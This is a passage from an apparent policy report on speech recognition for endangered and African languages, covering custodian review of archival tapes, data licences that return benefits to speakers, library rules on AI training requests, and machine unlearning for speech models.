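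Those hours are the annotators' time, and annotators can work only on tapes that the custodian has cleared. Roy Barker's review limits progress more than annotation does, but nobody timed his sorting with and without the text. At two words a second, the English in the remaining 96 hours would come to about 156,000 words, which a fast reader could finish in about ten hours.

But that would not necessarily turn a decade into a few days. Playing ten hours of tape takes less than two working days, so listening time alone cannot explain why he gets through only about ten hours a year. San and colleagues do not explain the pace. If he spends most of the time deciding, consulting relatives or doing other work, a transcript will save him less time. He could still use it to find the tapes that are probably harmless and clear those first.

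The text has already helped with work on Muruwari spelling, which has no standard yet. On two tapes from 1969, Jimmie Barker goes through a word list that R. H. Mathews published in 1902 and, according to AIATSIS, corrects it. The team picks words from the list that may contain a particular sound, finds Barker's discussion of them in the English transcript, and extracts the audio of his pronunciation for the community to consider.

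### The computer, the model and the custodian

San and colleagues call their method "privacy-preserving", but how well it protects privacy depends partly on where the software runs, and they do not say which computers they used. The main programs are free to download, so an archive could run everything on a computer on site and would not have to rely on an outside service's promise not to keep the recordings. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) instead used Google Colab, an online service that runs programs on Google's computers, to process nearly 13 hours of interviews. Doing this with restricted tapes would give an outside company a copy before the custodian had made any decision.

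Whisper also runs on a laptop, and an archive might choose it because it is widely used. But *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that it writes sentences where nobody is speaking, based on tests with 1,810 clips of room noise, music and other sounds. On tapes that are mostly silence, an invented sentence could lead the custodian to restrict a harmless recording. San and colleagues' first step, which passes on only the speech, would remove much of this risk.

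Running the models on a local computer does not address where their training data came from. The Muruwari project's English recogniser was trained on named collections of audiobooks, volunteer recordings and telephone calls, and its language identifier on speech in 107 languages. San and colleagues do not discuss what those speakers agreed to. The project uses the models to protect one family's recordings, so it would be awkward if other people's recordings had been used to train them without permission. Still, the identifier does not need to learn Muruwari in any depth, and a replacement trained on better-documented speech could do the same job.

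The team did not release the audio or the transcripts, which it had no permission to share. It published its code and "all experiment artefacts". If the artefacts include the fine-tuned recogniser, its weights were influenced somewhat by Jimmie Barker's English, but a recogniser produces text and cannot generate speech in his voice.

The design also needs a custodian whom others recognise. Jimmie Barker's grandson is an obvious choice for tapes on which his grandfather speaks alone, but the 1971 tapes include other people. Emily Horneville discusses Muruwari with Barker on two of them, and Jack O'Lantern supplies words in Wangkumara, another language. Their relatives might have their own views about access. The software would have to classify Wangkumara as either English or Muruwari, because the researchers trained it on only those two languages.

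A custodian will eventually need a successor. AIATSIS's *Sound recordings collected by Jimmie Barker, 1970* (2006) allows the "closest living relatives" of Roy Barker and Susan Upton to give permission for copying. Many older collections have no such rule, so nobody would be entitled to read the text the software produced from them.

Roy Barker wants the public to be able to hear much of the collection. He joined the Australian National University in 2021 to lead a project on the tapes, whose aims include an online portal and a talking dictionary. The Department of Infrastructure, Transport, Regional Development, Communications and the Arts' *Muruwari Ngulli Yaandibu (Muruwari we speak)* (2022) records a grant of A$165,000 towards an audio dictionary and a podcast. Barker gave the original tapes to the institute in 2023, according to Central News (2023). That December, the institute still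 listed the conditions for copying and quoting the 1971 tapes as under review.

### Hawaiian text and a borrowed recogniser

*Mai Ho‘omāuna i ka ‘Ai* (Chaparala, Zarrella and colleagues, 2024), named after a Hawaiian saying meaning "Don't waste food", examines whether written Hawaiian could improve Whisper's transcripts. There were only dozens of hours of transcribed Hawaiian speech, but millions of pages of Hawaiian newspapers. As in the earlier Muruwari work, the researchers used a model that others had trained, but their recordings were already public, so they needed no custodian to sort them.

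They trained a small language model on about 1.5 million words of modern Hawaiian. Whisper proposes possible transcripts as it works through a recording, and a program ranks them by combining the two models' opinions:

score = α × log P(text) + (1 − α) × log P(text given the audio)

The first probability comes from the Hawaiian model and the second from Whisper. With α at 0, only Whisper's probability is used. The best α was 0.25, which cut the WER from about 22% to about 20%. The gain was small but consistent when the team repeated the test. The test had only 57 clips, less than eight minutes of speech, from a public collection called Ka Leo Hawaiʻi.

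Even the improved system made mistakes that a learner of Hawaiian might copy. It wrote *‘O Lāhaina ke kapikala kahiko o Hawai‘i* ("Lahaina is the old capital of Hawaiʻi") as *O Lahaina ke kapikala hiko o Hawai‘i*, leaving out the opening glottal stop (a catch in the throat), the long-vowel mark in *Lāhaina* and the first syllable of *kahiko* ("old"). The team thinks fine-tuning on enough transcribed Hawaiian could correct such errors.

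Chaparala and colleagues had permission for all the modern Hawaiian texts. In their acknowledgements, they thank Puakea Nogelmeier of the publisher Awaiaulu for letting them use a book first serialized in a newspaper in 1905 and 1906. They did not announce a release of the text or the language model. Their method leaves Whisper's weights unchanged, so the Hawaiian text influences only a small separate model, which the team can withhold or delete.

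They had no such control over the Hawaiian already in Whisper's training data. That data includes 338 hours of audio labelled Hawaiian and paired with English text, and the researchers did not know where it came from. They thought their test clips were probably not included, because they knew of no English transcripts of those recordings. They urged OpenAI to release more information about its data "for the benefit of humanity".

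Hawaiian organisations have since started collecting speech themselves. Larry Kimura, one of the paper's authors and a professor at the University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo, told UH Hilo (2025) that transcribing an hour of archive recordings takes about 30 hours, including several drafts. The project, Lauleo, aims to build a speech recogniser that will speed this up. Its partners include Awaiaulu and Te Hiku Media, according to the University of Hawaiʻi (2025). Lauleo asks people to record their voices through an app. Kamehameha Schools' *Lend your leo to new ʻōiwi-run app meant to amplify 'ōlelo Hawaiʻi* (2025) presents this as a step towards dictation in Hawaiian. Contributors therefore know in advance that they are helping to train a recogniser.

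## Licences that set conditions and return money to speakers

Common Voice, like Lauleo, collects speech from volunteers. They read sentences aloud on a website, and other volunteers check the clips. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, runs the website and says about 750,000 people have contributed in more than 300 languages. It publishes the recordings under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up all the rights in a work that the law allows its owner to give up.

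Anyone may therefore copy the clips, train a product on them and sell it. A company does not have to credit the volunteers or give anything back, and nobody can withdraw the permission later. Some groups object to these terms. Maseno University in Kenya, which worked with Mozilla on a different licence for Dholuo speakers, explains that people whom outsiders have long exploited may not want to give their data to foreign technology companies for nothing.

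Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, tell a composite story based on their conversations with African researchers. Four friends use a grant to build a collection of labelled text in 20 African languages, and the funder releases it under CC0. A global company turns it into a translation tool that local schools and start-ups cannot afford. Because the story is a composite, it isn't evidence that this has happened. Okorie, a legal scholar at the University of Pretoria, also reports that funders of African datasets typically require CC0, and that many language researchers at one workshop used open licences they didn't fully understand.

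### A fee that pays for more recordings

Lelapa AI, a South African company, and the transcription firm Way With Words tried to use licence fees to fund new data. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes their licence and the first dataset under it, ten hours of isiXhosa speech. Eight paid speakers recorded themselves at home reading articles from a government magazine.

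Researchers may use the recordings for free if they give credit, don't use them commercially and release any adapted version on the same terms. Companies must request a separate agreement and pay a fee, though the licence waives the fee for African companies. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African.

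Under the commercial agreement, all proceeds go to one of the contracting parties, which may spend them only on new datasets in isiXhosa or, if the parties agree, other African languages. The eight readers get no share, though the money could pay them or other speakers to make new recordings. Rajab and colleagues write that ownership stays with the communities who speak the language, but the published extracts from the agreement mention only the contracting parties and no body that represents isiXhosa speakers.

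Rajab and colleagues project that this cycle could take the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume a monthly income that starts at 1% of the cost of the first dataset and grows by 20% a quarter. If new speech costs as much per hour as the first ten hours did, that income is far too small. The first month's income would pay for six minutes of speech, and the full year's for a little over an hour and a half. Reaching 893 hours would take more than 500 times as much money, or far cheaper recordings.

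Training on the dataset cut the word error rate of one of Meta's MMS models from 35.6% to 31.0%. That model had learned partly from recordings of New Testament readings, and Meta is not known to have asked the readers for permission. The project was designed to prevent extraction, but it still relied on those recordings.

### Terms that depend on the user's country

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) sets different terms depending on the user's country. Okorie, Omino and colleagues launched it in Dakar in September 2024, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. Users in developing countries, meaning all those that the World Bank does not class as high-income, may use, change and share a dataset for free. They must put adapted versions under the same licence and keep them within the developing world. According to CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, users elsewhere must first pay a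 royalty or provide another benefit, such as access to computers, training or a role in building the product.

Okorie and Omino base their argument on a 2022 judgment by South Africa's Constitutional Court. The court held that copyright law could not require blind readers to get permission on the same terms as everyone else, because the requirement caused them particular hardship. Okorie and Omino reason that an open licence also treats people in different positions the same way, and so favours whoever already has the computers and capital to use the data.

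A user's country is a much cruder measure of disadvantage than blindness, though. A large Kenyan bank could use Dholuo recordings free of charge, while a Dholuo-speaking student in London would apparently owe a benefit, because CIPIT describes the favoured users as citizens and residents of a developing country. Chinese technology companies also get the free terms, which Tarkowski (2026) criticises in *NOODL: An experiment in equitable data licensing*. Lelapa AI had argued for separating Africa from the rest of the world, and did so in its own licence.

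It is also unclear whether a Kenyan start-up may sell its product in Kenya. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may use the data commercially only outside Africa and the developing world, and CIPIT's summary agrees. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. If Okorie and Omino are right, a start-up could sell a Dholuo dictation app in Boston but not in Kisumu, where people speak Dholuo. This disagreement between the licence's own designers and an outside expert will make any cautious developer hesitate.

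By April 2026 only one dataset, Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025), used NOODL. It contains 51 hours of speech from 59 adults who read Dholuo sentences into their phones. Community representatives learned about the available licences in workshops and helped choose NOODL, which gave them far more say than volunteers who accept a website's standard terms.

The dataset's page weakens the licence, however. Users from developed countries "are encouraged to establish partnerships" that benefit Dholuo speakers, for example through scholarships or translation tools. Under NOODL, the provider names the benefit due, so a company could argue that this provider has asked for nothing definite. The page also forbids users to share the dataset, although the licence permits sharing within the developing world. It bans models that imitate the speakers, yet lists text-to-speech among the intended uses.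 A synthetic voice that blended many speakers might comply with the ban, but the usual kind, modelled on one person, would not.

### A marketplace for datasets

Mozilla now offers an alternative to CC0. In November 2025 it launched the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where dataset owners choose the licence and decide who gets access (Mozilla Foundation, 2025). The platform includes DhoNam and Common Voice. *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (Axios, 2025) reports that some owners want only projects in their own region to use their data, while others want it used only for research.

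Owners can also set a price. They receive the whole fee, and the buyer pays Mozilla another 5%. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the payment system as "forthcoming" in June, and Digital Humanities Now's *Resource* reported that it opened on 30 July.

"Owner" here means whoever uploads the data, which may be a university or a company rather than the speakers. Only verified organisations can list datasets for sale, according to Pangeanic, a commercial data firm that was among the first to sell on the platform. A village with recordings but no legal body would need an organisation to act for it. Sellers can set good terms, but the platform cannot ensure that they share the fee with the people on the recordings.

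A platform has one advantage over a licence attached to a loose file. People who download the data accept a contract, and because DhoNam's terms forbid copies elsewhere, Mozilla should be able to tell who obtained the recordings legitimately. The compilers of the UCLA datasets have no such record. But Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) and *Data Provider Terms of Use* both replace jury trials and class actions with individual arbitration, a private procedure for settling disputes, so several communities with the same complaint against the platform could not sue it together.

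### Two partnerships with Google

Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C., and Google made a dataset of African American English. Their project, Elevate Black Voices, collected about 600 hours of speech from people in 32 states. In June 2025, the partners announced that Howard would own the dataset and control its licensing, and that researchers at historically Black colleges and universities would get access first. Google may use the recordings to improve its own products.

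Unlike most language communities, Howard has lawyers and staff to handle requests for its recordings. It can refuse companies that ask later, or charge them. But it has already agreed to let Google use the recordings, and owning them does not give Howard any ownership of the speech recognisers that Google improves with them.

Google also pays for the Australian Aboriginal English project and set its goal, a better speech recogniser. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* acknowledges that this kept Indigenous people from having full control over the project's aims. The University of Western Australia obtained a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property in the research agreement of November 2023. The clause commits the parties to "work collaboratively" on agreeing how far Australian protocols apply, but it does not specify who owns the recordings or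 what Google may do with them.

The team pays the speakers, and an Indigenous Advisory Committee will advise further on whether to open the corpus to everyone. The project's two university linguists, Celeste Rodríguez Louro and Glenys Collard, keep an earlier collection closed because it contains stories of dispossession and suicide. Leaving such stories out of the new corpus protects speakers from exposure, but if the corpus becomes open, other companies will be able to use it without owing the speakers anything.

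### Swivuriso and its ban on voice cloning

African Next Voices, a project with partners in several countries, recorded more speech than any of the conditional licences covers. Its South African dataset has about 3,000 hours in seven languages, according to *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025). The team paid more than 2,300 people to record and had them sign consent contracts. Much of the speech is spontaneous, with speakers answering questions such as which fruit they like best and why.

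Marivate and colleagues released it all under CC BY 4.0, which requires only that users give credit. Four of them had worked on the conditional licences. Marivate, a co-founder of Lelapa AI, helped to write the Esethu paper with Dale Dunbar and Graham Morrissey of Way With Words, and Okorie designed NOODL.

Marivate and colleagues say they chose an open licence because restricted datasets are hard for researchers in poorer countries to obtain. They also write that the choice "underscores the shortcomings" of standard licences, which can weaken a community's control over its own material. The Gates Foundation and Meta funded the project. They do not say that either funder required an open licence, but Okorie's remarks about funders suggest that a fee-charging licence would have been hard to agree.

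To protect the speakers, the team added an ethical use statement that restricts voice cloning. Most speakers recorded about an hour and some recorded more than two hours, far more than current cloning software needs. The statement is weak protection because CC BY permits adaptation for any purpose and, as Marivate and colleagues acknowledge, rules out additional legal restrictions. Somebody who cloned a voice from the dataset could argue that the licence allowed it. The statement may still deter companies that care about their reputation, and speakers may have legal rights over their own voices that a dataset's publisher cannot give away.

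### Fifty hours for a commercial product

Suppose a Californian company wants 50 hours of speech for a dictation product, and a start-up registered and based in Nairobi wants the same.

| Recordings and licence | Hours | Californian company | Nairobi start-up | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, Dholuo (CC0) | 120, of which volunteers have validated 30 | Free | Free | Nobody |
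| DhoNam, Dholuo (NOODL) | 51 | Owes a benefit before use, though the dataset's page only encourages one | Free, but must share adapted data and may not be able to sell at home | Dholuo speakers, in whatever form the provider names |
| Esethu isiXhosa set | 10 | Negotiates a fee | Applies, then pays nothing | Makers of new recordings |
| Swivuriso, isiXhosa (CC BY 4.0) | 504 | Free, with credit | Free, with credit | Nobody |
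| A priced set on the Mozilla Data Collective | Varies | Owner's price plus 5% | Owner's price plus 5% | The owner |

The Californian company has little reason to pay for any of the conditional sets. For Dholuo, it could use the 30 validated hours in Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* and hire a few speakers to check 20 more. For isiXhosa, the free set is fifty times the size of the Esethu one. Sellers can charge only for what the free sets lack, such as a rare dialect, medical vocabulary or good evidence of consent.

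Fifty hours of speech would also be of limited use. When Marivate and colleagues trained Whisper on isiXhosa with one pass through the data, its word error rate was 39.6% with 50 hours and 24.2% with 250 hours. A company that needs hundreds of hours would have to negotiate with many small owners or use Swivuriso.

Sometimes a company cannot tell what it may do with the data. Mozilla Data Collective's *ddd-kenya-luhya-70hrs-asr* (2026) offers 70 hours of Luhya, another Kenyan language, under CC BY 4.0, which permits commercial products. But the same page describes the data as "for research and scientific use only". A careful company would write to the owner rather than rely on the licence.

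The company would need Howard's permission to use the African American English recordings, and Howard could refuse. The company could not yet plan on using the Aboriginal English recordings, because that project has not settled the conditions of access.

### Fees and wages

None of these schemes has reported any licence income reaching speakers. Rajab and colleagues give only projections. In an April 2026 report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, Tarkowski describes NOODL as an experiment without significant use and reports no case of a company providing a benefit. Mozilla's paid datasets have been on sale only since the end of July, and the announcements do not mention any purchases.

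The money that speakers are known to have received was payment for recording. Lelapa AI and its partner paid eight people, the Swivuriso team paid more than 2,300, and Meta paid speakers of several hundred languages for its own recordings. Such payment is immediate and does not depend on whether the product succeeds or a company keeps to a licence, but it does not increase if the recordings later turn out to be very valuable.

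Licence fees would have to be large to make much difference to individuals. If a company paid $20,000 for DhoNam and Maseno divided it equally, each of the 59 speakers would get about $340. The same sum would give each of Swivuriso's speakers less than $9. For large groups, it therefore makes more sense to spend the money on new recordings or a school's computers, as Esethu and NOODL propose in different ways. NOODL's designers also offer a "split sheet" on which contributors agree in advance what percentage each has contributed. This is a simple way to avoid later quarrels, and a project could use it with any licence.

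### From the recordings to the model

A licence fee for the recordings does not determine who may use a model trained on them. NOODL requires "adapted material" to be shared on the same terms, and CIPIT defines this as a modified version that requires the provider's permission. A cleaned or re-cut set of clips clearly fits this definition. It is doubtful whether a speech recogniser does, because its weights contain no recordings and CIPIT's summary does not mention models. The public part of the Esethu licence does not mention them either.

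Rajab and colleagues published the speech recognisers they trained on the isiXhosa recordings "for public use", but their paper doesn't specify the terms. Unless the terms forbid it, a foreign company could avoid paying for the recordings by downloading a model trained on them.

Other licences let users do as they like with a trained model. Under SPDX's *Open Use of Data Agreement v1.0*, a trained model counts as a "Result" as long as it contains no more than a minimal part of the data, and the agreement puts no restrictions on Results. A community could instead write conditions on trained models into a contract, for example that any model trained on its recordings must be free for its schools. Those conditions would bind the company that signed but not a stranger who later obtained the weights.

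NOODL avoids part of this difficulty by requiring a benefit before use, so a company would have to pay before it has a model. DhoNam's ban on voice cloning is also well aimed because it forbids the training itself, not only the sharing of files. Enforcing either condition is much harder. A finished recogniser seldom shows which 50 hours it learned from, and Tarkowski asks what recourse communities would have if a company broke the terms. A NOODL licence ends automatically when a user violates it and resumes if the user corrects the violation within 30 days. Losing the licence would worry a company only if it still needed the recordings for training.

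### Conditions that reach the wrong people

Licence conditions burden small developers more than large companies, which have lawyers to read them. A start-up in Nairobi that improved DhoNam could not put its version on an ordinary public site, because people in rich countries would download it. Many African start-ups register in the United States to attract investors. If such a company's largest shareholder were an American fund, it would fail both of Esethu's tests and have to pay, even if all its engineers worked in Lagos.

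Licence conditions can also make datasets hard to combine. Esethu's research terms and NOODL each require adapted data to carry the same licence, so a researcher who merged recordings from both could not publish the result without breaking one of the licences, unless the owners agreed. Data under CC0 can be combined with data under any licence.

The case for fully open data is strong for a language with millions of speakers and no working speech recogniser. Whisper's word error rate on the Setswana part of Swivuriso was 223%, because it added so many words that nobody had said, and training on the new data cut the rate to 13%. Any student or clinic can repeat this training without asking permission or proving where their shareholders live. An open licence also takes no work to administer, which matters to teams like Junker's in Ottawa that have no time to answer requests. If free recordings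 lead several companies to compete, speakers may get cheap tools sooner than a licence with conditions would bring them money.

That argument depends on companies selling the tools at affordable prices, and the company in Okorie and Omino's story doesn't. Te Hiku makes the same objection to open release in its Kaitiakitanga licence. Being called the owner of open data helps only a little. Google's *Introducing WAXAL*, for example, presents a collection of African speech, including Dholuo, that anyone may use under an open licence, while its African partners "retain ownership". The partners can expect credit, but they cannot refuse a user who keeps to the licence.

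Open release also suits recordings made for speech technology better than stories that elders told for their families. The Swivuriso speakers knew what their recordings were for, and the team told them to leave out personal matters. The arguments for sharing their answers about fruit and farming do not apply to an archive of ritual songs.

Without a suitable licence, a collection may not be released at all. Rajab and colleagues recount that an earlier team translated more than 5,000 sentences into English from Oshindonga, a language variety of Namibia and Angola. The team did not publish them because it could find no African-centred licence under which the people who had made the data would benefit. For such a collection, a licence with conditions would give researchers more data than they have now.

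## How archives answer requests for AI training: the 2026 Statement of Shared Practice

Esethu and NOODL cover new recordings, whose makers could choose the terms before release. Archives mostly hold older material that other people entrusted to them. When Leo Lo took charge of the University of Virginia (UVA) Library in 2025, AI companies were running short of open web data and approaching research libraries about unpublished letters, photographs and oral histories, according to UVA Library's *Joining Forces*. Each library answered alone, without knowing what companies had offered the others.

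Lo wrote rules for UVA's collections, and a group of libraries turned the principles behind them into commitments that any institution can sign. Their *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026) took effect on 3 April. The twelve founding signatories are the university libraries of Virginia, Duke, Florida State, Northwestern, Oklahoma State, Rice, Tulane, Florida, Rochester, Wisconsin–Madison, Washington University in St. Louis and Wayne State. According to Colgate University's *AI Archival Protocol*, there were 19 signatories by June, and their representatives meet every month. None of the founders is a specialist language archive, but university libraries often hold recordings of small languages among the papers of linguists who taught there.

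### Four kinds of request

Signatories require a company to specify whether it wants material for retrieval, fine-tuning, general model training or evaluation. The statement does not define these terms, but in their usual sense, retrieval means that software searches the collection when a user asks a question and answers from the items it finds. If the archive takes an elder's story out of the index, later answers will not draw on it. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to the recordings. General training combines them with a huge quantity of other data to build a model meant for many purposes. Evaluation uses them only to test a model, although the company still gets a copy.

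Signatories prefer retrieval because the material stays under their control. Retrieval works well for a historian who wants to find every interview that mentions a flood. It does much less for a community that wants a speech recogniser, which requires training a model. Li and Niehues found that models given a few recordings in the prompt still transcribed small languages poorly.

Lo's *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (2026) allows "narrow" models, trained only or mainly on particular collections, if the library can have them shut down. A version of Whisper fine-tuned on six hours of an archive's tapes does not quite fit this definition, because nearly all its training data came from elsewhere. But the protocol leaves room for it, because deleting that version serves the rule's purpose by removing everything it learned from the tapes and leaving the original Whisper unchanged.

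Companies may also describe their requests wrongly. Lo's *UVA Archival AI Protocol Implementation Toolkit* (2026) has five questions for staff who are unsure whether a request counts as training, including whether a tool sends material to a server outside the library's control and whether removing the material afterwards would be technically impossible. If any answer is yes or unknown, staff treat the request as training. This will misclassify some harmless transcription services, but the library can correct that mistake later.

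### Digitising money, a ledger and a year's trial

Many libraries have tapes they cannot afford to digitise, and a company may offer to pay for the work in exchange for training rights. Signatories evaluate the digitisation and the training rights as separate agreements. Lo argues in *Memory Without Origin* (2026) that otherwise a single payment buys rights whose value may keep growing. Lo also warns about contracts that do not mention AI but let the digitising firm keep copies and use them as it likes.

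Treating digitising and training as separate offers lets a library accept the first and refuse the second. A company that wants only the data will presumably then withdraw its offer to digitise. That is a serious loss if the tapes are decaying, because the library would need to find money elsewhere to digitise them before they become unplayable.

Signatories start from a presumption against approving broad commercial training in which a library could not realistically trace or control the use of its material, though they may still approve any request. The presumption covers only commercial training, although a general model built by a government would absorb recordings in the same way.

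Signatories share information about requests in a confidential ledger, which records the type of request and the general structure of the terms. Lo's reason for sharing is that companies know what terms each library has accepted, while the libraries don't know one another's. The ledger leaves out prices, presumably to avoid suspicion of price-fixing, although a library in negotiations would most like to see them. Only signatories have access, so a speaker's family could not use the ledger to find out that a company had asked for the tapes.

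The commitments expire after a year, on 3 April 2027, unless signatories renew them. Signatories are due to meet by February 2027 to decide. The commitments have no legal force, and UVA Library's *Frequently asked questions about the AI Statement of Shared Practice* promises no penalties for imperfect implementation. They do not apply to agreements that a library made before it signed, or to published works that many libraries hold.

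The Statement's practices apply to collections that a library "stewards" without owning, but Lo's rules for UVA exclude such collections. At a language archive, Lo's rules would leave out much of the holdings, because depositors often keep their rights.

The statement's largest gap is that none of its six commitments requires a library to ask the people on a recording, or their community, before it approves training. Lo's toolkit tells staff to consider the CARE principles for Indigenous material and, where consultation is warranted, to wait until it is complete, but the toolkit is not part of what libraries sign.

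### Disposition or access?

The statement's central claim is that training a foundation model is "a disposition decision, not an access decision". Archivists use "disposition" for what finally happens to records, such as transfer to another institution or destruction. Lo explains that when a reader asks to see a document, an archive says yes unless it can identify a specific harm, but when an archive takes a permanent step with its collections, it needs a positive justification. Lo argues that training needs such a justification because nobody can undo it, and compares this with the conservator's rule against irreversible treatments.

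Authors Alliance, an American non-profit that promotes wide access to knowledge, rejects the comparison. Its *Library and Archives 101* points out that archives do not claim a right to destroy a published book if they later dislike how its author used their papers. The group objects to UVA's demand that companies trace a model's output to particular archival items, because current methods can only estimate how much a training document influenced an answer. In its view, a condition that nobody can meet is a ban based on the user's technology, even when the documents are harmless. Companies with legal departments could also handle negotiated agreements more easily than small users could.

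"Disposition" is an awkward word for an act that leaves the tape on the shelf for the next reader. Irreversibility does not distinguish training from ordinary access either, since a library cannot recall what a historian has published. Lo's better argument is that training loses the link to the source. A reader can follow a historian's footnote back to the interview and find that the historian misunderstood it, but cannot trace a model's weights back to an interview in this way.

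Training on language recordings can produce a system that transcribes an elder's language or speaks in the elder's voice, which a historian does not gain by quoting the elder. Neither side discusses this further difference. Authors Alliance accepts restrictions on specific material that carries specific risks, and recordings of one of a language's last speakers would often qualify. It argues that existing law can deal with deepfakes made from oral histories, but its argument concerns living people, and many speakers in archives are dead. Its objection is much stronger for a company founder's business letters than for these recordings.

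### Taking a recording out of a model

Lo's argument depends on how permanent training is. Developers cannot find an elder's story in the weights and delete it, because each clip changes many weights slightly and other clips change the same ones. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that removing data from a model usually means training a new model without it.

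This method is certain to remove the recording's influence, but it is expensive. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a review of the research, describes even partial retraining as prohibitively costly for the largest models. A developer can afford to repeat the fine-tuning of a small recogniser. But retraining may remove less than a family expects. If other people's recordings of the language stay in the training data, the new model will still transcribe the language and may still write sentences much like the elder's.

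Developers can prepare for withdrawals before they train. They might divide the data into ten parts, train a separate model on each and combine the results, so that a withdrawal means retraining one model instead of ten. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a language model to which each data owner contributes a module trained on the owner's own computers. Whoever runs the model can leave out a module without retraining the rest, so an archive could require a removable module before approving a request. The statement leaves room for such advances by limiting its claim of irreversibility to "current training methods". The modules would not help with models already trained in the usual way.

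Machine unlearning takes less computing. It adjusts a trained model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) used this method to try to make an English recogniser trained on 100 speakers forget five of them. For comparison, the researchers trained another model without the five. They then built a simple classifier to guess, from the numbers inside each recogniser, whether a speaker had been in the training data, and tested it on new clips from the five speakers.

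| Model | Classifier's score on the five speakers | Word error rate on the five speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 100 speakers | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| Trained without the five | 52.7% | 11.1% |
| Unlearning by reversed training | 64.4% | 99.6% |
| Ok and colleagues' method | 52.6% | 9.6% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so the ordinary recogniser had kept a trace of the speakers. Reversed training, which pushes the model towards mistakes on the unwanted recordings, left that trace in place and destroyed the recogniser's ability to transcribe the five people's speech. Ok and colleagues instead targeted a middle layer, the first where the five speakers were much easier to detect in the ordinary recogniser than in the model trained without them. They used the other 95 speakers' recordings to preserve accuracy. The result closely matched the model trained without the five.

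This result is useful because an elder who withdraws a recording would probably still want a dictation program to work. Some researchers instead aim to make a recogniser fail to transcribe a particular person. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025), which tests unlearning on a small Whisper model, treats this failure as something the person might request for privacy.

Ok and colleagues' experiment still differs greatly from the problem an archive faces. Their speakers read English sentences in clean recordings, and the underlying model had already learned from far more speech. After unlearning, the classifier scored 74.8% on the other 95 speakers, compared with 70.4% before, so those speakers may have become slightly easier to detect. Passing one classifier's test also does not prove that nothing remains. If a small language has only one recorded speaker, it may be impossible to remove that speaker's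 influence and keep the language.

The method also requires all the training data, including the recordings it is meant to remove, so a company that deleted its data after training could not use the method. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes a method that needs only the unwanted recordings, but *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) identifies a basic problem with methods of this kind.

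Suppose two models learn from the same datasets in opposite orders. Their weights will differ slightly. Yu and colleagues proved, for a simplified type of model, that reversed training makes the difference grow with every step. In the simplest case:

difference after t steps = (1 + m)^t × difference at the start

Here m depends on the unwanted data and the step size. If the difference starts at 0.1 and m is 0.1, the difference is about 11.7 after 50 steps. Because the two models move apart, they cannot both match the one model that retraining would have produced. The developer cannot tell from the unwanted data alone which of them is closer.

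Yu and colleagues saw the same divergence in real language models. They trained several on the same four datasets in different orders, then used identical procedures to make them forget one dataset. The effect on the models' mathematics scores varied by more than 20% depending on the order. The models generally forgot most slowly when they had learned that dataset last. If that also holds for speech, models would tend to forget archive recordings slowly, because fine-tuning on a small language's recordings usually comes at the end. Speech may also be harder to unlearn than text regardless of order. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers found it significantly more difficult.

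The proof does not cover methods that also use the remaining data, like Ok and colleagues', or models that developers designed for removal.

Even perfect unlearning would correct only the copies that the developer controls. A company that runs a recogniser on its own servers can replace it for everyone overnight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall all the copies. There is also no guarantee that users will install a corrected version. Meta and OpenAI have already published the weights of speech models. A company's plans for publishing the weights may therefore matter more to an archive than a promise to try unlearning.

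### Interviews with forms from 1978

Suppose a university library has 200 hours of interviews from 1978, half in English and half in a language with few remaining speakers. The interviewer gave the tapes to the library. Each speaker signed a form that allows use for "any educational purpose" and doesn't mention computers. The library then receives four requests for the recordings.

| Request | Class | Likely answer under the statement and UVA's rules |
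|---|---|---|
| Library staff want to transcribe the English with software on the library's own computer | Retrieval | Yes, after checking for restrictions |
| A university team wants 40 clips to test its recogniser | Evaluation | Possible, if the team works on the library's computers or the library can enforce deletion |
| A community school wants a recogniser for its language | Fine-tuning | Possible, if the library can have the model destroyed |
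| A company offers to digitise everything and wants it for a general speech model | General training | Presumption against the training, with the digitising offer considered separately |

Lo cites "any educational purpose", which might seem to cover the school and perhaps the company, as an example of old wording drafted without irreversible training in mind. The toolkit tells staff to refer forms with such wording to lawyers and refuse training in the meantime. Training is also off by default where a form does not mention AI, and the library needs no new consent for this default because it is not claiming any new right.

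This is a sensible answer to the company but a less satisfactory one for the school, because it counts a speaker's silence about such uses in 1978 as a reason not to build a speech recogniser that the speaker's grandchildren may want. The library would have to ask for permission. Lo recommends, but does not require, contacting living donors of high-value or high-risk collections, and here the donor is the interviewer. The speakers' families and community have a better claim to decide than the interviewer, but the library may not have current addresses for them.

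The toolkit suggests that staff tell donors, "We will not let your material disappear into AI systems we cannot control." A library can promise not to authorise training, but it cannot promise to keep interviews out of those systems if they are already online. The toolkit acknowledges that staff cannot stop researchers from uploading public material to outside services. Courts can also override an archive's restrictions. Authors Alliance mentions embargoed records on the violence in Northern Ireland, which Boston College had to release because of litigation.

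Lo prefers to use a copy of Whisper on the library's own computer for the English interviews. This keeps the 1978 speakers' recordings from going to another company, but OpenAI trained Whisper on web recordings whose sources it has not named.

### When nobody asks

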